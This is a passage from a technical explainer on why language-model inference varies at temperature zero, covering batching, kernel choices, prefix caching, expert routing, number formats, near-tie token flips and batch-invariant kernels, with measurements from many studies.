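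The exceptions all involved models with weights compressed to small integers. The GPU has to turn these back into floating-point numbers, a step called dequantization, and some kernels for this step add their results atomically. Qwen3-8B, compressed with the GPTQ method, gave identical results with vLLM's Marlin kernel. When Cankaya switched Marlin off, vLLM fell back on an older kernel, ExLlama, and the log probabilities changed from run to run. Cankaya also traced varying results from Kimi-K2-Thinking to the dequantization of its 4-bit weights. The common explanation is correct in these cases, and an operator can sometimes remove the problem by choosing another kernel.

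Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, including each rounding, to check what a provider has run. For one type of layer in Qwen3-4B, the program matched every bit of the intermediate results on four types of NVIDIA GPU. For an attention layer processing 4,000 tokens of text, it matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared. These matches are stronger evidence against chance timing than any number of repeated runs, because no program could predict an order of additions that depended on how hot the chip was.

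Rounding makes the order of additions matter, as the common explanation says, but something other than timing has to change that order. In nearly all of Cankaya's tests, the software set the order by fixed rules based on the shapes of the matrices, the number format and the library version. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, changed the intermediate values of Qwen2.5-7B by 1% to 5% on an A100, but moving from 12.8 to 12.9 did not change them. A running server keeps the same software, but the shapes of its matrices change whenever requests join or leave the batch.

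## How other requests on the server change the arithmetic

The shapes of the matrices change so often because modern engines revise the batch between forward passes, so that waiting requests can take the places of finished ones. Engineers call this continuous batching. If an engine ran each group of requests to the end before starting the next, requests with short answers would leave their places empty until the longest one finished. According to Zhao and colleagues, the number of requests, the number of tokens, the mix of lengths and each request's row can all differ from one pass to the next.

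Operators batch users' requests together because running a separate pass for each user would cost too much. In BF16, each weight takes two bytes, and each token uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so a GPU decoding a single request does about one operation per byte it loads. With 100 tokens in the batch, it does about 100. Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches because each expert processes only some of the tokens. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (2026) gives the example of a layer that has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them, so a batch of 8,192 tokens gives each expert only 256 on average. In such a layer, the number of operations per byte rises from about 1 to over 100 as the batch grows from 1 to 4,096 tokens.

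Engines reduce some of this variation by padding batches to fixed sizes. Launching many small kernels one at a time is slow, so for decoding an engine records the whole sequence of launches in advance at certain batch sizes, as a "CUDA graph", and replays the recording. It adds a dummy token to a batch of 31 so that it can use the recording for 32. Going from 31 requests to 32 may therefore leave the matrix shapes unchanged, while going to 33 moves every request to a larger recording.

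### Tiles and split sums

A matrix library has many ways to multiply the same matrices. It cuts the output into rectangular tiles for the processors to work on and chooses the tile size to suit the shape of the inputs. The shape also determines whether the library splits each sum into pieces (split-K) and how many, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the effect with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two processors. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it between the processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each processor can take whole rows, so the kernel adds from left to right, a + b + c + d. Suppose the numbers are 255, 1, 1 and 1, and the kernel rounds to BF16 after every addition. The total is 258 when the row is alone and 256 when it has company. (Real kernels usually keep the running total in FP32,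 so their discrepancies are much smaller.)

The batch size can also change which instructions the GPU uses. The GPU's tensor cores, which are built for matrix arithmetic, multiply a whole tile at once, and different instructions may add the products in different orders. An instruction for tiles of length 256 wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so a fast kernel uses an instruction for smaller tiles. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the fastest kernel for a single request usually avoids the tensor cores.

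The lab also tested the effect of batch size directly by multiplying a row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25. The inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000, and each sum contains large positive and negative products that nearly cancel. Ignoring signs, the products in each sum total about two billion, so the difference is less than a millionth of that.

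Here, other requests affect a result only through the shape of the batch, not through their text. Most standard matrix kernels also give a row the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given size. Stream-K is an exception. It balances the load by splitting the sums for different tiles in different places, so a request's position in the batch can also affect its result.

### Attention, sums across GPUs and expert layers

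During decode, a request has only one new token, but attention has to combine the keys and values of all the earlier ones. This is a long sum with few outputs, so kernels often divide it among processors, a method called split-KV. With a context of 1,000 tokens, a kernel on an idle server might divide the sum into four pieces of 250 tokens. On a busy server, other requests occupy the processors, so the kernel may not split the sum at all. FlashInfer's scheduler picks the largest pieces that still keep the whole GPU busy, so their size depends on the amount of work in the rest of the batch. FlashAttention-3, the attention kernel that Xin and colleagues examined, can use from 2 to 256 splits and also sets its tile width according to the batch.

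When a model is split across several GPUs with tensor parallelism, the GPUs must also add their partial results after each divided layer. Engines choose the algorithm for this step, called an all-reduce, by the size of the message. If each token has 8,192 values in BF16, the message is 16 kilobytes for one token and a megabyte for 64, so a busier server may use a different algorithm. One common algorithm arranges the GPUs in a ring, divides the message into chunks, and starts the sum for each chunk at a different GPU, so a token's position in the message can change the order in which its partial results are added.

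For mixture-of-experts layers, engines look up kernel settings in a table built from earlier measurements. SGLang tunes for 18 token counts and uses the settings for the count nearest to the number of tokens in the batch.

Changing the settings doesn't always change the bits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Xin and colleagues found that all 18 tuned settings gave exactly the same results as the setting SGLang's deterministic mode uses. But when they compared two tile widths for attention in another model, 31 of 32 log probabilities differed. They found nothing in the source code that distinguished the two cases, so engineers have to measure whether a change of settings affects the results.

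They also tested whole engines in November 2026, on four H100 GPUs at temperature 0. Each test ran a request in a reference batch, then ran it again, usually after changing the other requests, its row in the batch or the amount of text in the prefix cache. The test then compared the first 16 log probabilities from the two runs bit by bit. With standard settings, vLLM 0.26.0 failed 19 of 24 tests on Llama-3.1-70B but 2 of 23 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A development version of SGLang failed 9 of 26 tests on the Llama model and 5 of 26 on the Qwen model.

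### Long prompts in pieces

A long prompt can delay the next token for other requests, so engines often split it into chunks, a method called chunked prefill. The default chunk in vLLM is 2,048 tokens, according to *Token-Budget-Aware Pool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Inference* (2026). But a prompt may not get a full chunk. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes an engine in which each prefill batch has a fixed token budget. If a prompt doesn't fit into the remaining budget, the engine processes the part that fits and continues in the next batch.

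Suppose the budget is 2,048 tokens per batch and a user sends a prompt of 3,000 tokens. On an idle server, the engine splits the prompt into pieces of 2,048 and 952. If someone else's prompt has already taken 1,048 tokens of the first batch, the pieces are 1,000 and 2,000.

The boundary changes the matrix shapes and can also change the order of additions within attention. Some kernels process the keys and values already in the cache separately from the new ones, as vLLM's Triton attention kernel did in September 2025. If such a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, it handles 128 new tokens in four blocks. If 80 of them are already in the cache, it needs three blocks for those and two for the other 48, so it adds up five partial results instead of four. Kernels can avoid this, and LMSYS kept chunked prefill available in SGLang's deterministic mode.

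### The prefix cache

The prefix cache also divides a prompt into an old part and a new part, but its boundary depends on what the server has already processed. The cache matters most for agents, programs in which a model repeatedly calls software tools and reads the results, because every model call resends the whole conversation. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) analyzed public records of coding agents and found a median of 42 model calls per session. Each turn added about 350 tokens to a context that eventually reached 16,000 to 40,000 tokens.

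*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, September 2026) measured how this reuse affects the answers. In the main test, Patodiya ran 80 agent episodes of about ten requests each, with the prefix cache on and off. Decoding was greedy, and the server handled one request at a time on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, so no two requests shared a batch. The test covered ten combinations of model, number format and engine. The engines were vLLM 0.11.0 and llama.cpp, which is popular for running models on personal computers.

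With the cache off, none of the 800 repeated episodes differed from the first run, even in the log probability of a single token. Turning the cache on changed the course of 36.2% of the episodes for Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp with 16-bit weights, and 75.0% with 4-bit weights. In vLLM, which ran the same model only at 16 bits, it changed 62.5%. The first difference typically came in one of the first four requests.

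Those figures come from a single order of episodes. Patodiya then repeated the llama.cpp test with ten random orders, and separately compared cached and uncached answers to 100 single math questions:

| Weights of Qwen2.5-7B | Episodes changed, one order | Episodes changed, mean of ten orders | Math answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 36.2% | 37.4% | 2% |
| 8-bit | 61.3% | 59.5% | 43% |
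| 4-bit | 75.0% | 82.5% | 43% |
| 3-bit | 77.5% | 77.1% | 60% |

At 16 bits, the cache rarely changes the answer to a single prompt but changes more than a third of the episodes. In an episode, one different token can change a tool call, and the tool's reply then changes every later prompt.

The likely cause is again the shape of the calculation. An agent's second prompt contains the model's first answer, and the cache holds the keys and values that the engine computed for that answer one token at a time during decode. Without the cache, the engine processes the same tokens together as part of a long prompt and may use different kernels. This is an inference, because Patodiya didn't trace the individual kernels, but it agrees with a test by Qin and colleagues, in which decode and prefill gave different logits even in SGLang's deterministic mode.

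Compressed weights seem to make the problem worse mainly because of the kernels that process them. When Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format and ran them on the 16-bit kernels, the share of changed episodes fell from 81.9% to 33.4% on the same four orders. For compressed weights, llama.cpp uses one kernel for up to eight tokens and another for longer inputs. Both first round the model's intermediate values to 8 bits, which can turn a tiny difference into a whole rounding step. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this rounding from that of switching kernels.

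Cached serving is still deterministic if the cache starts in the same state. After restoring the cache to a known state, Patodiya served each math question twice from the cache and twice without it. In all 12 sessions, the two cached answers matched each other, and so did the two uncached ones. In a test of whole episodes, Patodiya overwrote the cache with the same dummy prompt before each episode. The cached runs then agreed on all 205,472 tokens, regardless of the order of the episodes.

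The contents of the cache are part of B in the formula from the first section, and the user learns little about them from the response. In these tests, llama.cpp reported how many tokens it had reused but not how it had originally computed them, and vLLM left the field for the number of reused tokens empty. Neither engine clears its cache between runs by default. A llama.cpp command meant to erase the cache reported success but left the data in place.

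Leftover state can therefore change the results when someone repeats a series of requests. By default, llama.cpp also keeps a second cache, which stores entire conversations in the computer's main memory. With it on, 31 of 80 episodes changed when Patodiya ran the 4-bit model a second time on the same server. With it off, the only episode that changed was the first, which had started with an empty cache in the original run. In vLLM, no episodes changed when each run began on a freshly started server, but when the server kept running, 7 of 80 changed in one session and 22 in another.

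On a shared server, much of the earlier traffic comes from other users. Their requests may leave a common prefix in the cache or push out someone else's. Patodiya's tests don't show how much this adds, since they used one stream of requests and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The cache changed many answers without making them measurably better or worse. With the cache on, 13 of 1,300 math answers went from wrong to right and 7 went from right to wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a similar result from vLLM 0.23, where turning on the prefix cache changed the text of 34% to 47% of greedy answers to GSM8K problems, depending on the model, but barely changed average accuracy.

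### When other requests' data enters the calculation

The effects described so far would not exist with exact arithmetic, because the other requests only change how the engine groups and rounds a user's own numbers. In some systems, the contents of other requests also affect the calculation, so fixing the order of additions is not enough to make the output repeatable.

One way this happens is through limits on experts. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router scores the experts for each token and picks the best few. If too many tokens choose the same expert, that expert becomes a bottleneck, so some systems cap the number it may process. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual formula:

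capacity = k × C × N / n, rounded to a whole number

N is the number of tokens in the batch, n the number of experts, k the number of experts per token, and C a margin the operator chooses. With 96 tokens, eight experts, two experts per token and C = 1, each expert takes at most 24 tokens.

Suppose a batch contains two requests of two tokens each, and the same expert scores highest for all four tokens but has room for only two. A simple router assigns tokens in batch order, so the first request's tokens fill that expert. The second request's tokens must go to another expert or skip the expert step. The second request would have had a different answer if it had come first, and more precise arithmetic would not prevent this difference.

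Hayes and colleagues showed that other requests could change an answer from the open model Mixtral-8×7B after they added a tight limit to it. The standard version has no limit, so it doesn't have this problem. *RankLane* (2026) notes that such limits are mainly a feature of training systems, and *MoEBlaze* (2026) traces them to early designs such as GShard and Switch Transformers. Newer models often do without them even in training. For example, the model in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses "dropless" routing, in which experts process every token sent to them. Engines that use continuous batching normally route each token independently of the others, according to *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026).

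Optimizing for speed could bring the dependence back. A large batch uses many experts, and the GPU has to load the weights of each one. *XShare* (2026) proposes adding up the router's scores across all the tokens in a batch and using only the experts with the highest totals. The experts available to one user's tokens would then depend on what other users had written.

Number formats can also make one request's results depend on the other requests in its batch. FP8 stores a number in 8 bits, and in one common version the largest value is 448. To make good use of this range, an engine can find the largest intermediate value in the whole batch and scale everything so that this value becomes 448. If the largest value is 4.48, the engine multiplies everything by 100. A value of 1.1 becomes 110, which FP8 rounds to 112, so it now stands for 1.12. If another request adds a value of 5.6 to the batch,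 the multiplier drops to 80. The 1.1 then becomes 88, which FP8 can store exactly, so it still stands for 1.1.

This is still a rounding effect, but it depends on another user's data rather than on the order of additions. Xin and colleagues therefore say that batch-invariant serving in FP8 needs either a separate scale for each token or a scale the operator fixes in advance.

### The GPT-4 conjecture

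Expert limits once seemed a good explanation for GPT-4's varying answers. When developers asked OpenAI staff in 2023 why the model wasn't deterministic at temperature 0, the staff said they were confused too and suspected bugs or nondeterminism in optimized floating-point code. This account comes from 机器之心's *你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?*, a Chinese article about a blog post by the developer Sherman Chann.

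In that post, from August 2023, Chann argued that the cause was batching in a mixture-of-experts model. The idea came from a Google DeepMind paper, *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023), which notes that full experts leave some tokens assigned to them unprocessed. Chann's evidence, as summarized in Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), was that GPT-4, and possibly some versions of GPT-3.5, varied substantially more than OpenAI's other models. The theory spread to OpenAI's forum, where a reply in *Why the API output is inconsistent* described the model as deterministic for a batch but not for a single sequence.

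That description fits the 2025 batching analysis well, but the analysis also applies to models without experts. Llama-3.1-70B, which has none, failed more of Xin and colleagues' tests in both engines than Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Thinking Machines Lab also got 1,000 identical greedy answers from Qwen3-235B, another mixture-of-experts model, by switching to batch-invariant kernels. Those kernels would not have stopped full experts from dropping tokens, so dropped tokens can't explain why its answers varied on the standard kernels.

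Routing may still make rounding errors more harmful, because a slight change in the router's scores can send a token to a different expert. This could explain why GPT-4 varied more than other models even if its experts never dropped a token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues still listed capacity limits as an additional source of variation, which is correct for any server that enforces them. OpenAI has not said whether its servers enforced them in 2023, and Chann's comparison of models can't separate the effects of dropped tokens from those of rounding.

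## How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

Batching and caching usually change a logit by only a small fraction of a unit, so under greedy decoding they change the text only where the top two tokens are almost tied. If the change reverses their order, the rest of the answer may differ too.

### Near-ties

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example from greedy decoding in BF16. Two answers to the same question were identical until the model had to choose between "know" and "have". In one run "know" was more likely, at 49.75% to 43.91% for "have", while in the other "have" was more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

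The gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Here it was 0.125 in the first run and almost exactly zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in this range, moving one to the neighboring value would have closed the gap.

To measure how common such near-ties are, Cooper and colleagues recorded the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million tokens from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but about 1% of gaps were below 0.1 and about 0.01% were below 0.001. The share of gaps below a small value x was roughly ρx, where ρ was between 0.06 and 0.17.

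A flip happens when the second token overtakes the first. The shift in the gap has to be larger than the gap itself and in the right direction, so the chance of a flip per token is roughly

f ≈ ½ × ρ × size of the shift

In Cooper and colleagues' tests, moving a BF16 model to another type of GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, this shift makes f about 0.3%.

Changing the batch causes flips at a similar rate. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares the output of requests run in batches of various sizes with a batch-invariant reference, up to the first token that differs. It tests five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on two math benchmarks and a programming benchmark. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens flipped.

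In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices by Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16 when each text ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. All 62 flips were among the 4.3% of choices with a gap below 0.05. Running each text alone a second time produced no flips.

A coarse number format also creates exact ties, because two slightly different logits can round to the same value. *Vega-Fafnir* reports 296 cases in which Qwen3-0.6B's greedy text changed after a change in batching, padding or the number of tokens per pass. In 39% of these cases, the top two logits were equal in the reference run, although such ties occurred at only 1.5% of all positions. The largest gap between the top two logits in any of the 296 cases was 0.375.

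In four of the five models Chu and colleagues tested, the other run's token was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to reason at length before answering, about 10% of the flips involved a token outside the top 50, and these are hard to explain as near-ties.

### After the first flip

Long answers diverge more often because they contain more near-ties, and there is little sign that the rounding noise grows along the way. Yuan and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate as a model writes a long answer. Chu and colleagues tested this by comparing the KV cache of a batched request with that of the reference at every position. None of the five models showed a measurable upward trend in the difference before the first flip. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the difference stayed level until the flip, then jumped to 41 times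 its earlier size for the keys and 44 times for the values, because the two caches now held different tokens.

In an experiment reported in *LLM-42*, researchers ran 350 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again with ordinary batching at a load of six requests per second. Every answer was 512 tokens long. In a plot of 80 of these requests, the two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

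This measure compares tokens at the same position, so it can exaggerate how different the texts are. If one version contains an extra word, the rest of the sentence shifts position and no longer matches, even if its wording is the same.

### How long an answer stays the same

If every token has the same chance f of flipping, independently of the others, the chance that the first n tokens all stay the same is

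(1 − f)ⁿ

| Flip chance per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |

A model can therefore choose the same token 99.9% of the time and still change most of its 1,000-token answers. At the flip rates Chu and colleagues measured, changing the batch would alter almost every answer of several thousand tokens.

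The formula is a fairly good rough guide. In *Vega-Fafnir*'s test of checking four drafted tokens per pass, 32% of the answers had changed by token 64. At a constant rate, 54% would have changed by token 128, and 60% actually had. Cooper and colleagues used the formula to predict how many answers would differ between GPUs for 18 combinations of model, benchmark and number format. The median prediction was 1.5 times the measured value.

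The assumption that flips are independent and equally likely fails in several ways. Some prompts have more near-ties than others. With four drafted tokens per pass, 41% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers to GSM8K math problems changed, and 81% of its answers to easy science questions from the ARC benchmark did. Gaps of 0.25 or less were almost twice as common on the science questions. Using the average f across such prompts makes the formula underestimate how many answers stay the same. Suppose half the prompts have an f of zero and the other half have an f of 0.2%. With the average f of 0.1%, the formula predicts that 37% of 1,000-token answers stay the same, but 57% would.

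The shifts also aren't random, and different batch shapes sometimes round alike. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave the same flip count and noise statistics. In another, batching had no effect on 512-token texts but shifted the gap at more than half the positions in 256-token texts. A flip rate measured at one batch size and text length may therefore be wrong for another.

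A shift also persists after the load changes back, because the KV cache preserves it. In a test over 5,253 positions, *Vega-Fafnir* reports 42 flips when tokens were processed one at a time with a cache written by multi-token passes, compared with 40 when the cache came from the reference run and only the current pass was wider. A brief rise in load early in an answer could therefore cause a flip after the load has dropped.

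An experiment by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab shows that real runs can be far from independent. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the 103rd.

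If flips were independent and f were 0.1%, about 100 of the 102,000 tokens before that point would have differed. None did, so the chance of a flip must have been close to zero at those positions and much higher at the 103rd. If independent flips had been frequent enough that only 78 runs produced the most common text, the other runs would have produced hundreds of different texts, but they produced only 79. The runs probably clustered because many of them had the same batch shapes at the positions where flips were likely.

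### Changed text, changed answers and changed scores

The final answer often stays the same even when the text changes. Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 GSM8K test problems through SGLang in its standard mode, with greedy decoding, at three loads: eight requests at a time, 64 at a time, and all of them at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed with the load on 790 problems (60%), but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%). For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems (37%) and the answer on 16 (1.2%). In SGLang's deterministic mode, no text changed.

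The average scores changed even less. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0% at the three loads, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 94.7%, 94.9% and 94.6%. Each model's best and worst scores are four problems apart, so most of the Qwen model's 33 changed answers either offset each other or replaced one wrong answer with another.

*Vega-Fafnir* reports something similar for multiple-choice science questions. Among 192 changed texts in which both versions named an option, the option differed in two. There is also no reason to expect one version to be better. The researchers compared Qwen3-0.6B's BF16 choices with those of an FP32 copy at 5,380 positions. The choices differed at 34 positions when the BF16 model processed one token at a time, and at 24 when it checked several at once.

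Which of these changes matters depends on the use. An auditor who reruns a request to check the output needs the same text, as does a test that compares outputs word for word. A person who asks one question cares whether the answer changes, and a stable average doesn't help them. A researcher comparing two models cares about the average score. A few changed answers have little effect on that score if the benchmark is large and the model gets most of it right, but they can have a large effect on a small, hard benchmark with long answers.

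### Long reasoning on hard problems

Yuan and colleagues tested that case in 2025. They used two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and two ordinary ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each model in vLLM with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The benchmarks were MATH500, three sets of programming problems and AIME 2024, a high-school math competition with 30 problems.

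The table shows the standard deviations of accuracy (in percentage points) and length (in tokens) across the 12 set-ups on AIME 2024. The length figure is an average over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 |
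| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 119 |

The first figure is the source of the often-repeated claim that accuracy varies by "up to 9%". It is a standard deviation, so the full range is wider. On the six A100 set-ups alone, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems, or 37% to 53%. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can produce this spread. The same model's standard deviation on the 500 problems of MATH500 was only 1.0 point.

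The reasoning models' long answers give them more chances to flip, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' top two tokens were often very close in probability. Their answers were longer partly because they could write up to 32,768 tokens in the test, while the other models could write only 2,048.

No single choice of set-up solved the problem. Token probabilities were slightly steadier in larger batches, but accuracy was not. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, the standard deviation of accuracy was 7.2 points among set-ups with batches of 8 and 12.6 points among those with batches of 32.

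Averaging several sampled runs measured accuracy more consistently than one greedy run. Across the six A100 set-ups in BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME score had a standard deviation of 5.4 points with greedy decoding. With random sampling at temperature 0.7, the standard deviation fell to 1.7 points for the average of 16 runs and 0.4 for the average of 64. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend sampling many answers and reporting error bars, or using FP32 if a researcher can do only one greedy run.

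Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison in September 2026 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Llama-3.2-3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In BF16, 31% to 100% of answers differed between at least two of three GPU types, depending on the model and benchmark. On the same GPU, up to 25% differed between repeated runs because the batches had changed. They also found that a Llama-3.2 test that ran past midnight compared different prompts, because the model's prompt template inserts the current date. Up to 38% of the answers differed for that reason alone.

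### More precise arithmetic as a partial remedy

If flips come from rounding, a format with more fraction bits should reduce them. FP16's rounding steps are eight times smaller than BF16's. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the smallest nonzero shift in the logit gap and the 99.9th-percentile shift were also 8.00 times smaller in FP16. On an NVIDIA L4 GPU, the batch changed 320 of 32,640 choices in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

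Over long answers, the benefit of FP16 is less impressive. Yuan and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, again across 12 set-ups, were:

| Format | Problems with any change in text | Average position of first difference | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 99.6% | token 65 | 1.0 points |
| FP16 | 86.0% | token 395 | 1.1 points |
| FP32 | 5.8% | token 1,826 | 0.1 points |

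With FP16, the first difference appeared about six times later, but most of the answers were long enough to diverge anyway, and accuracy was no steadier. Switching formats can also change the answers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and Zhou, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware, using six models and three benchmarks, and found that the text differed for 49% to 100% of prompts.

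Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 gives much more consistent results than BF16 but roughly doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, saves memory by storing the weights of the model's matrix multiplications in BF16. It converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before use, so all the arithmetic is in FP32. With LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored exactly 43.3% on AIME on all six A100 set-ups. On MATH500, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 points, the same as with full FP32.

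LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, but decoding is still slow. Cooper and colleagues point out that it writes a temporary FP32 copy of every weight matrix on every forward pass, and the GPU has to read that larger copy. Reading weights takes up much of the decoding time, so storing them in BF16 does little to improve speed.

Two methods that take less compute have larger drawbacks. Du and colleagues repeat only the last step of the forward pass, which produces the logits, in FP32, and only when the top two logits are close. With small batches on an A10G GPU, this raised the share of answers that matched exactly between BF16 and FP16 by 22 to 36 percentage points and added a few percent to latency. At batch sizes of eight or more, the benefit disappeared because most of the error came from earlier layers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained small models to have wider gaps between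 their top two tokens. The share of GSM8K answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

FP32 makes flips rare but doesn't eliminate them. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, LayerCast, which computes in FP32, reduced the typical shift between an A100 and an L40S from 0.063 to 0.000018, and at most 0.51% of answers to any benchmark differed between GPU types. But the logits were bitwise identical at only 4% of positions, because the kernels still added in different orders. The number of near-ties narrow enough to flip shrinks in proportion to the shift. Arithmetic that is ten times more precise therefore gives about a tenth as many flips, and only exact arithmetic would eliminate them.

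## Batch-invariant kernels: adding in the same order whatever the load

A batch-invariant kernel adds a token's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch, so it makes the same rounding errors every time and produces the same bits. Logits can therefore be repeatable without exact arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab released a set of such kernels in September 2025, and vLLM and SGLang built their deterministic modes from these and similar kernels.

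Engineers only have to replace reductions, because an operation that treats every value separately, such as doubling it, has no order of addition to change. The main reductions on each GPU are in RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention, and there is also the all-reduce if several GPUs share the model. In each case, the fast kernel adapts its method to the batch size to keep the GPU busy, and the batch-invariant kernel can adapt less.

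### RMSNorm: one row per processor

RMSNorm rescales each token's list of values so that they stay in a manageable range as they pass through the layers. It divides the list by its root mean square:

y = w × x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here w is a list of learned weights and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean requires a sum over the whole list, which has 4,096 values in Llama-3.1-8B.

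When a batch has many tokens, a kernel can assign each token's list of numbers, called a row, to a single processor. A larger batch gives each processor more rows but doesn't change the order in which each row is summed. With only four tokens, this method leaves 128 of an H100's 132 processors idle, so a fast kernel may split each row among several processors, which changes the order of additions.

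The batch-invariant kernel in vLLM assigns each row to a single group of threads. The group works through the row in pieces of 1,024 values, adds up the squares in each piece in FP32, and adds the result to a running total. A row of 4,096 values always takes four pieces in the same order. Small batches leave some processors idle, which the lab accepts because those batches finish quickly anyway. A kernel could instead divide every row among several groups at every batch size, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, it would then do extra work on large batches, which have enough rows to fill the GPU.

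The measured slowdowns depend heavily on how well the kernel is written. In January 2026, *LLM-42* reported that the lab's RMSNorm kernel was up to 50% slower than SGLang's standard one, while a batch-invariant version that SGLang had written in Python was up to seven times slower. Both add in a fixed order, but the Python version runs each step of the formula as a separate operation. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues measured slowdowns of 2.12 to 5.61 times for RMSNorm, averages and softmax, but the RMSNorm steps in one decode pass of Qwen3-235B-A22B took only 0.20 milliseconds longer in total.

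### Matrix multiplication: one tile size and no split-K

Tiles of 128 by 128 divide a matrix multiplication's 1,024-by-1,024 output into only 64 pieces, too few to use all of an H100's multiprocessors. In such cases, standard libraries use split-K or change the tile size or the tensor-core instructions.

The batch-invariant method uses one configuration for every batch. In vLLM's BF16 kernel, every tile is 128 by 128. A single processor computes each entire sum, working through it 64 terms at a time from first to last and keeping the total in FP32.

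This is wasteful for small batches. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B is decoding a single token and reaches a layer that turns 14,336 values into 4,096. The tile has room for 128 tokens, so 127 of its rows are empty. As in the earlier example, only 32 processors are busy. Each takes 224 sequential steps, while a four-way split-K would need only 56 and a short final addition.

Other chips have the same problem. Modular's *amd_4wave_split_k_matmul*, a kernel for AMD's MI355X, is meant for batches of up to 64 tokens. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, 64-by-64 tiles create only 128 pieces of work, too few to keep the whole chip busy, so the kernel uses split-K to create more.

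Thinking Machines Lab argued that language models rarely need split-K, because it helps only when the batch and the layer's output are both small, and most layers have thousands of outputs. The lab's kernel was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. According to *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, an explanation of the lab's method, most of the slowdown occurred at very small batch sizes.

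*LLM-42* reports a much larger gap. On the same Llama layer as above, cuBLAS reached 527 TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), while the lab's kernel peaked at 194, 63% less. The paper attributes the difference to the kernel's lack of split-K and of two techniques for newer GPUs. One uses special hardware to move tiles from memory, and the other has separate groups of threads do the loading and the calculating. Split-K probably explains little of the gap in peak speed, because kernels usually reach their peak on large batches, which have plenty of tiles. If so, engineers could recover much of the loss by writing a better kernel, without changing the order of additions.

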